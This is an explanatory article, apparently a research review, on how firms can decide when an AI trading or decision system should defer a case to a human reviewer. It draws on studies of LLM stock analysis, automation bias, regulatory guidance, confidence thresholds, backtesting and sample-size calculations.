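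A portfolio manager's track record can also mislead because it covers trades the manager chose to make, often in familiar companies, while escalated cases are assigned. If the manager did worse on those cases, the firm would be slow to notice, since 200 reviews are too few to tell 51% accuracy from 55%.

### Analysts and language models on the same shares

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) compared professional analysts with 19 language models. Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies from Yahoo Finance, each of which opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. They used the shares' later returns to decide which rating would have been right, and counted about 30% of cases as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish.

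The analysts were right on 33.1% of the reports. Most models that read the full report, including its rating, were right on 32% to 34%. Someone who answered "neutral" every time would have been right on 40%.

The analysts rated 72% of the shares bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 bearish. Assigning the same mix of ratings at random would have been right about 32.8% of the time (0.723 × 0.300 + 0.274 × 0.399 + 0.003 × 0.300). The standard error of the analysts' accuracy is about 0.5 points, so their ratings seem to have contained almost no information about these returns.

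The comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysts, who did not write their ratings to predict which of three return groups a share would fall into. Hu and Zhao point out that ties to investment banking also give analysts an incentive to be optimistic. A fund's own reviewer would not have that incentive and might do better. The reports were not chosen for being difficult for a model, so the result covers only overall accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a professional's q is higher than the model's p.

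### When the model sees the person's answer

*Fin-Bias* gives firms good reason not to treat a model's agreement with an analyst's recommendation as confirmation if the model can see the recommendation. GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst on 87.4% of reports when Hu and Zhao removed the sentence containing the rating, and on 94.6% when they left it in. Its accuracy was 33.6% without the sentence and 33.0% with it. These figures imply that, when GPT-5 could see the analyst's rating, only 29% to 35% of the ratings on which they agreed were right.

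Hu and Zhao also replaced the analyst's rating with a false one. GPT-5 gave the false rating on 33.5% of reports and GPT-4 on 48.8%. The average across all 19 models was 38%, although the figure in the paper's text is about 30%.

Some of these matches could be coincidence, because a model might have chosen the false rating without seeing it. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time when the report contained no rating, so coincidence can explain at most 12.6 percentage points of its 33.5% match rate. The false rating must account for the other 21 or so. The smaller Gemma-7B shows no sign of copying by this test, since it matched the false rating on 11.5% of reports, below the 12.4% on which it had disagreed with the real one.

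Deleting the rating does not make the model's answer independent, because the rest of the report still supports the analyst's view. Hu and Zhao therefore also deleted every sentence that contained a strongly subjective word. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 33.9% to 35.9%, and the best model, Yi-1.5-9B, reached 37.7%, but all the models were still less accurate than always answering "neutral" would have been. Hu and Zhao conclude that the models were thinking more independently. The models may instead have answered "neutral" more often because most of the praise was gone, which would raise accuracy by itself.

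A model that checks an analyst's work should therefore assess the company from its accounts and news before it is given the analyst's recommendation. Language models already make many of the same errors, and giving them the same analyst's opinion adds another source of shared error.

### What a supervisor adds to a model's stock picks

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, argues that language models need substantial human oversight to pick shares well. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score every share in Spain's IBEX 35 index. They then calculated the return on a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest-scoring.

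One paper compared a simple question about which shares would beat the market with a structured prompt that specified 12 measures, such as earnings growth and recent news sentiment, and how to weight them. In a supervised version, a person reviewed every score from the structured prompt and had the model correct its errors over several rounds. The paper calls this version chain-of-thought reasoning, though the term usually means only that a model writes out its steps.

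| Average over the four models | Simple question | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Monthly information ratio (that return divided by its volatility) | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on all 35 shares | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Supervision added 0.80 percentage points to the monthly return. The structured prompt alone had already added 1.89 points, and for that a person only has to write the instructions.

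Accuracy fell slightly with supervision, by about 12 correct predictions out of 1,400, and fell for three of the four models. Accuracy can fall even when returns rise, because it covers all 35 shares while the portfolio holds only ten. Supervision might improve the extreme scores without improving the rest. The average F1 score, which balances the different kinds of error, rose slightly, from 0.543 to 0.552.

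Chance could also explain the higher return. The return rose by 1.5 points for ChatGPT and 1.2 for Perplexity, but by only 0.3 for DeepSeek and 0.2 for Gemini. Perplexity's information ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.65. Calculated from the reported returns and ratios, the standard error of each model's average monthly return is between one and just over two points. The difference between a model's supervised and unsupervised returns could be estimated more precisely, because the same market moves affect both, but the paper doesn't test it. The paper emphasises that all four supervised portfolios had statistically significant returns, compared with two of the four unsupervised ones, but this doesn't show that supervision made a significant difference. DeepSeek's supervised result was also significant only at the 10% level.

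Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also argue that unsupervised models are unstable. ChatGPT's monthly accuracy with the structured prompt ranged from 34.3% to 71.4%, a gap of 37 points. With only 35 predictions a month, a forecaster with constant skill would typically have a gap of about 26 points between its best and worst months out of ten, and more if the shares moved together. Much of the instability may therefore be noise.

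#### Separating the person from the extra prompts

The supervised models received both a person's corrections and more rounds of prompting. The paper credits both, since asking a model to explain its steps can help it find its own mistakes. To isolate the person's contribution, the study would have needed a version in which a program asked the models to check their work the same number of times. The paper recommends such automated checks but does not report returns for them.

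The timing may also favour supervision. The portfolios started on the first trading day of the month, but the supervised dialogues could continue later. Although Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk restricted the dialogues to information from before the cut-off, a person working on the scores later in the week may know how prices have moved since, and that is hard to ignore completely. In live trading, the review would also have delayed the trades.

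The return also excludes the cost of the supervisor's time. At $400 per review, the figure used earlier, checking 35 scores a month would cost $14,000 per model. A gain of 0.80 percentage points a month would cover this only for a portfolio of at least $1.75 million.

The study's main limitation for deferral is that the person reviewed every score, rather than only those selected by model confidence or disagreement between models. The study therefore can't show whether either signal would have found the scores that needed correction.

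#### The mistakes a person can catch

The paper's list of errors gives a better idea of what a reviewer can contribute. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, a different company. Others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign or added debt in dollars to a market value in euros. One calculated a weighted score as 0.71 instead of 0.56. A competent analyst can correct such errors without being able to predict the share price, so the person's advantage on these cases could be large.

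Low confidence probably would not send these cases to a person. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe a "fluency trap", in which models give wrong figures with coherent, persuasive explanations. When they asked models to fix a mistake, the models often gave confident corrections that still contained it. One model lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty", but it had no method for choosing the adjustment. A program that recalculates weighted averages and checks company identifiers would find some of these errors more cheaply than a person, without relying on the model's confidence.

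The paper gives no error rates, but it reports that newer versions of the models made fewer mistakes. If that continues, reviewers will find fewer mistakes to correct, and whether review is worthwhile will depend more on how well they can forecast returns.

### Overrides and combined forecasts

When a fund manager rejects a model's trade, the rejection is a natural test of human judgement if somebody records what the trade would have earned. The zero-money trading agent described earlier had only two strategy changes rejected, far too few for such a test.

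Comparing the returns of whole funds reveals little about whether people decide better on the cases handed to them, even if the difference is large. *Man vs. Machine*, by Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, compares hedge funds whose managers make day-to-day decisions with funds that follow systematic rules. It covers 6,955 equity funds and 2,182 macro funds, which trade on broad economic trends, according to CXO Advisory, a site that summarises investment research. The paper counts a fund as systematic if its description contains a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model". That label doesn't show how often a manager overrides the model, and a fund in the other group may use models without mentioning them.

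Studies that combine human and machine forecasts are also easy to mistake for evidence about deferral. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that people and AI together often outperform either alone in equity analysis. But a combination can be better even if the person has no advantage on any type of case. Suppose the errors in a person's and a model's return forecasts both have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5. The error in the average of the two forecasts then has a standard deviation of

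√((100 + 100 + 2 × 50)/4) = 8.7 points.

Handing the case to a person would replace the model's forecast with one that is just as inaccurate, so the standard deviation would stay at 10 points. If a firm already pays for a person's forecast, averaging it with the model's may work better than choosing between them.

### Automation bias and the length of the queue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It matters for deferral because the reviewer usually sees the model's proposal. *Fin-Bias* shows models copying people, but none of the investment studies discussed here measures how often reviewers copy a model.

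The possible cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a reviewer accepts the model's answer without thought on a share a of cases, whether or not the answer is right, and judges the rest independently. The reviewer's accuracy is then ap + (1 − a)q, and the advantage over the model shrinks from q − p to

(1 − a)(q − p).

With p = 0.50 and q = 0.54, the reviewer's full advantage is four percentage points, and a $400 review at the earlier stakes needs two points to break even. The review therefore loses money once the reviewer copies more than half of the model's answers. A high approval rate alone isn't enough to detect this copying, because a careful reviewer would also approve most of a good model's proposals.

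IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, suggests giving reviewers a concise approval request that includes the main risk factors and a confidence score. A summary saves time, but an inflated score, like those of the language models tested on stock news, could make automation bias worse. A low score might instead encourage the reviewer to check the case more carefully. A firm can avoid this influence by asking for the reviewer's own answer before showing the model's answer and score.

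Workload also affects q. A reviewer's total daily benefit is the number of cases multiplied by the average gain on each. Suppose a reviewer handles ten cases a day with an advantage of four points, which is worth $8,000 at the earlier stakes. If a new cut-off sends the same reviewer 40 cases a day and the rush reduces the advantage to one point, the total is still $8,000. If the advantage falls further, the extra cases leave the firm worse off, because the reviewer also does worse on the cases they used to handle well.

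Human review can also account for most of the cost of running an automated system. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the language model's tokens. Trading has different costs, but the estimate suggests that human review shouldn't be treated as free.

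### What financial supervisors ask for

Regulators in the US and Singapore ask for human oversight, but published accounts of their documents don't show any requirement to use model confidence or agreement between models as the trigger. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) is meant to help US brokerage firms identify risks and set up controls. Its section on generative AI covers logs of prompts and outputs, and human review with regular checks for errors or bias, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA also regards agents that act without human sign-off as a risk, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that list human oversight among the controls for AI, and it plans to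 consult on further guidance for agents in 2027, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions must meet the part that includes human oversight by 7 October 2028, according to the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. In July 2026, MAS also published SAFR, a framework for checking an agent's proposed action before it is executed. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds, then approves the action, rejects it, flags it for monitoring or sends it to a person. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). An institution could presumably use a confidence score as one of its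 risk thresholds, but it would have to justify that choice itself.

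## How should an escalation rule be set and tested?

A firm should set its escalation rule based on the costs of errors and reviews. It should then test the rule on later decisions against simpler alternatives, including deferring the same number of cases at random. Testing is harder than setting the rule because confirming an accuracy gap of a few percentage points takes thousands of cases. Rules that combine several signals have found errors in medical images, content moderation and the verdicts of language-model panels, but the studies discussed here did not test them on investment decisions handed to a person.

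### What counts as a decision, and as a right one

A system that buys a company's shares through 40 small orders has made one judgement, and logging it as 40 decisions would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Overlapping outcomes also overstate the evidence. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a follow-up to *When Alpha Breaks*, treats the 2,218 days of the gate's test as only about 111 independent observations, because each day's ranking depends on returns over the next 20 trading days. The 14-month holdout contains only about 14. The gate's AUROC in the holdout was 0.750, and the published 95% interval of 0.624 to 0.845 looks too narrow. With 14 independent observations, the standard error would be at least 0.13, and the interval would reach down to about 0.5, the level of chance.

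The horizon should match how long the fund holds the position. Singh and Rezaeimanesh held positions for five sessions in their sizing test, so they fitted their correction to five-session returns, even though the models had predicted the next session. They fixed the holding period in advance, but when they tried 12 horizons, the gain stayed positive up to eight sessions and weakened after that. A firm that picks its horizon after seeing the results can therefore easily make its rule look better than it is.

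A decision is right if it makes money after costs, and predicting the direction of the price isn't always enough for that. *From Prediction to Action* (2026) compares a model trained to predict price direction with one trained on the results of trades that close automatically at a set profit or loss. The model trained on trade results won less often (48.9% of trades against 51.4%) but had a higher Sharpe ratio (1.47 against 0.92). Its total gains were 1.74 times its total losses, compared with 1.28 times for the direction model. These figures imply that its average win was about 1.8 times its average loss, so it could break even by winning 35% of its trades, while the direction model had to win 45%. An escalation rule that counts only wins and losses would favour the direction model, even though it was less profitable.

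### What to record

For every case, including those the system handles alone, the firm should record the time, the price, the model version, each model's answer and raw confidence score, and the action taken. For a reviewed case, the firm should also record the person's answer, how long the review took, and the price when the review ended. Keeping each model's answer, instead of a single agreement score, lets the firm try a new rule later without running the models again.

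The firm then adds the outcome of every case. Average confidence or agreement can't replace outcomes, because neither has to change when the market does. Sanderink proves a limit for any detector that tries to tell a normal period from a broken one using only scores computed from the inputs:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + δ)/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates on normal and broken periods. δ measures how much the inputs differ between those periods, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If the inputs have the same distribution in both but their relation to returns has changed, δ is 0 and the detector can't do better than chance. The limit also applies to disagreement between fixed models, since their answers depend only on the inputs.

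Sanderink illustrates this with photographs. Averaging the predicted errors over 10,000 images detected artificial corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a firm sorts 1,000 logged decisions by whether its model was confident and whether a panel of models agreed. Suppose also that a person would be right 53% of the time in every group. As before, a trade gains or loses $10,000, placing it costs $100 and a review costs $400. The accuracies below are invented.

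| Group | Decisions | Model right | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, agreeing | 500 | 54% | $700 | $100 | Act |
| Confident, disagreeing | 150 | 51% | $100 | $100 | Act (tie) |
| Unsure, agreeing | 200 | 52% | $300 | $100 | Act |
| Unsure, disagreeing | 150 | 50% | −$100 | $100 | Defer |

Only decisions where the model has low confidence and the panel disagrees should go to a person. When the model is confident but the panel disagrees, the benefit of a review only covers its cost, so the firm gains nothing by using staff time on it. This result depends on the person being right 53% of the time on the hardest cases. At 52%, sending those cases to a person would lose $100 per case, and the system should abstain instead.

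A firm that can't estimate its costs can base its escalation rule on the number of cases its reviewers can handle. In *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2024) tested this approach on customers' requests for BMW to pay part of a repair bill after the warranty had expired. Their system uses conformal prediction to list the plausible decisions for each request, and passes the request to an expert if the list is empty or too long. Raising the permitted error rate generally shortens the lists and sends fewer requests to experts, so a firm can set this rate to suit the staff available.

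When the system handled about 70% of requests, it matched the past decisions of BMW's experts on 98% of those. When it handled every request, the match rate fell to 92% for labour costs and 90% for parts. The test can't show whether the experts decide well, so a fund has to measure that separately.

Confidence thresholds from other fields are unlikely to suit trading. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives the example of automating predictions above 95% confidence and applying extensive oversight or a cautious default to those below 70%. That rule would automate almost none of the predictions from a well-calibrated trading model that is right 54% of the time.

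### Combining confidence and agreement

An either-or rule defers a case if the model's confidence is low or the panel disagrees. In the example, it sends half of all decisions to a person and lowers the expected profit from $410,000 with full automation to $400,000. Deferring only when both conditions are true requires 150 reviews and raises the expected profit to $440,000. An either-or rule makes more sense when a missed error costs far more than a review, as it might when people check documents for factual mistakes.

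A second model can instead estimate the chance of error from both signals. In finance this is called meta-labelling, which *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* credits to López de Prado. The four-group table is the simplest version, with one accuracy estimate for each combination of signals. A regression or a small neural network can use the scores without dividing them into groups, but needs more data to fit.

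Three recent studies test more elaborate combinations. None used investment data or had people decide the deferred cases.

#### A gating network for medical images

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained a small neural network to predict when a group of three or five image classifiers would be wrong. The network's inputs are the highest of the classifiers' averaged class probabilities and the entropy of those averages. Across twelve sets of medical images, the paper reports an area under the risk-coverage curve 68% lower than a standard ensemble's.

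On one set of head scans, combining the signals with a fixed formula reduced the area from 0.033 to 0.028, and the trained network reduced it to 0.009. Judging by the reported percentages, the test set had only about 30 scans. The standard ensemble rejected five scans and the network rejected two, and each accepted two wrong answers.

The input that the paper calls disagreement also doesn't measure how far the classifiers differ. If one gives a disease a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. With only two possible answers, the entropy depends entirely on the averaged confidence, so the network receives the same information twice. A trading firm that wants to use disagreement should directly measure how far its models' predictions differ.

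#### Escalation in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies when a language model that moderates online content should pass a case to a person. A second model, a regression, uses the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. These signals all come from one language model, so the study doesn't test agreement between models. The researchers chose the escalation cut-off on held-out data to minimise total cost, with a review costing 64% as much as an error.

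For GPT-4o-mini on text, the published cost is $127 when the system accepts every answer, $132 with the cheapest simple confidence threshold and $38 with the second model. Of about 900 cases, 331 were escalated with that threshold and 148 with the second model.

The cost formula overstates the savings because it leaves out the cost of each caught error and then subtracts that cost again. The published F1 scores imply that the second model caught about 105 of the 150 errors in the test. At $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review, the second model's 45 missed errors and 148 reviews cost about $118, compared with about $207 for the confidence threshold. The second model is therefore a much better filter than the threshold, but it saves only about 7% compared with having no human review, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

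#### Errors that a panel agrees on

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, looked for errors hidden by agreement. They used panels of 5 to 17 language models that judged answers to questions, with majority verdicts that were wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Their risk score, SCUR, combines three warning signs:

- the panel's overall preference is weak;
- a judge is unsure, or its confidence doesn't fit the preference inferred from the other judges;
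- the judges' probabilities change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the criteria (available for three of the five datasets).

The SCUR score can be calculated without a record of right and wrong verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, a set of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies, the panel was wrong on 34.3% of items. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half with the safest SCUR scores, so it was wrong on about 49% of the other half. When the researchers instead ranked items by how evenly the votes split, the panel was wrong on 25.2% of the safest half.

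SCUR also ranked errors better than four simpler measures on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. In a stricter test, Ba and colleagues compared only items on which every judge had voted the same way. Votes can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones there, so measures based on votes have an AUROC of 0.5. The judges' average confidence scored 0.621 and SCUR 0.693. Confidence can therefore add information even when all the judges agree, at least in tasks where the models are right much more often than they are on share prices. A fund could try something similar by reordering the evidence about a company and checking whether its models still reach the same decision.

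### Testing on later data

The firm needs three successive periods of past data: one to fit the model, one to choose the threshold and one to test the result. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses this arrangement and refits the model before each test period. It chooses settings by the loss after costs, under the same decision rule as in the test, and treats forecast accuracy as secondary. A second model that predicts errors needs its own fitting period. Ba and colleagues divided their cases at random. In a market, a random split would let the rule learn from trades made after the ones in the test.

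There should also be a gap between the fitting period and the evaluation period. If trades are judged by their 20-day return, the outcome of a trade made on the last day of the fitting period depends on prices from the evaluation period. Sanderink left a gap of 90 days in each of 109 monthly rounds. In their yearly tests, Singh and Rezaeimanesh dropped trades whose five-session holding period ran past the end of the fitting year.

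The firm should set a pass mark before it sees the test results. Sanderink required the stock ranker to reach a median RankIC of at least 0.04 in the holdout, and reports that it reached only 0.017.

### Baselines

The next table compares several rules on the same 1,000 decisions:

| Rule | Reviews | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | $410,000 |
| Defer 150 cases at random | 150 | $363,500 |
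| Defer when the model is unsure | 350 | $400,000 |
| Defer when the panel disagrees | 300 | $440,000 |
| Defer when the model is unsure and the panel disagrees | 150 | $440,000 |
| Abstain when the model is unsure and the panel disagrees | 0 | $425,000 |
| Defer everything | 1,000 | $100,000 |

Deferring the cases where the models are unsure and disagree earns $76,500 more than deferring cases at random, so the signals select cases well. But it earns only $30,000 more than full automation. Half of that gain comes from not placing bad trades, and the other $15,000 comes from the decisions people make on the deferred cases.

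Random selection is harder to beat when the data change over time. In tests outside finance, *The Confidence Gate Theorem* found that, on later data, confidence based on the amount of past data did no better than random abstention. On three occasions, abstaining on more cases made the remaining decisions worse. With scores based on model disagreement or on how recent the data were, this happened only once or twice.

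A volatility rule defers trades when prices are moving unusually fast. It is easy to compute, so a confidence score that merely follows volatility isn't worth adding. In Sanderink's tests, a rule based on the VIX index gave false alarms in 2019 and in both halves of 2023, when the strategy was profitable. The performance gate did better than the VIX rule but still lowered the Sharpe ratio, which would not have been clear from a comparison with the volatility rule alone.

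The moderation study also shows why an escalation rule should be compared with full automation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite moderated videos, using confidence thresholds cost $80, using the second model cost $45, and accepting every answer cost $42. Full automation was the cheapest of the three even though the cost formula favours escalation.

### How many cases the test needs

A success rate measured on 150 trades has a standard error of about four percentage points (√(0.25/150) = 0.041), which is as large as the gap between the best and worst groups in the example. Even if the accuracies in the table were the true ones, the unsure, disagreeing group would do better than the confident, agreeing one in about one in five logs of this size.

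For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling 54% from 50% takes about 2,450 cases per group. Only 15% of the decisions in the example combine low confidence with disagreement between models, so the firm would have to log more than 16,000 decisions to collect that many. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 9,800 cases per group.

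Comparing a person with the model takes fewer cases if both answer the same ones. Suppose their answers differ on 20% of cases and the person is three percentage points more accurate. Detecting that difference in accuracy would take about 1,700 cases if both answer the same ones, or about 4,350 cases each if they answer different ones.

### False gains from trying many thresholds

Suppose a model is right 52.5% of the time and none of its signals is related to its errors. An analyst tries 20 unrelated rules, each of which picks 150 trades to defer. By chance, the model will be right on only about 45% of the trades picked by the rule that looks best. Deferring those trades to a reviewer who is right 53% of the time appears to gain about $183,000. On new data, the model is right on 52.5% of the trades the same rule picks, and deferring 150 of them loses $45,000.

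Testing more cut-offs raises the chance that a useless one looks significant. In 20 independent tests of useless rules at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The chance is lower for 20 cut-offs on a single score, because they select overlapping trades, but it still rises with the number tried.

Holm's correction makes the standard for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh extended their sizing test to 2025, the correction raised the smallest of three p-values from 0.019 to 0.058.

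The choice of fitting period can mislead in the same way. The paper's main method gained 1.2 points a year when it was refitted yearly. In an exploratory test, the same method was fitted once, on the first half of 2024, and gained 21.3 points in the second half of 2024 and 15.7 in 2025. A firm that tried several fitting periods and reported only the best would greatly overstate how well its rule works. It should record every rule and period it tries, and use the final test period to test only one rule.

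### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

In the example, the system keeps 850 decisions and gets about 400 of them wrong. These 400 make up 84% of the model's errors, and 230 of them are in the confident, agreeing group. Most are due to bad luck, and no reviewer could have prevented them. An audit is meant to find the rest, such as a trade based on the wrong company's accounts.

The firm should pick the audited cases at random, and the reviewer should judge each one before learning the outcome. If the firm checked only losing trades, it would miss mistakes on trades that happened to make money. The trades can go ahead without waiting for the audit.

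If 1% of the decisions the system keeps contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including one. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance, but costs $120,000 at $400 per review. The firm can reduce the cost by sampling large positions more heavily, as long as it weights the results. If it reviews one in five large positions and one in 20 small ones, each mistake it finds counts as five among the large positions and 20 among the small.

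A random audit also measures the person's accuracy on cases that the rule would never send them. Without it, the firm might never learn that its analysts beat the model by more on some trades where the model is confident than on the uncertain trades it sends them. The firm can separately check unanimous calls that change when it reorders the evidence, but it should exclude those results from its estimate of the overall error rate.
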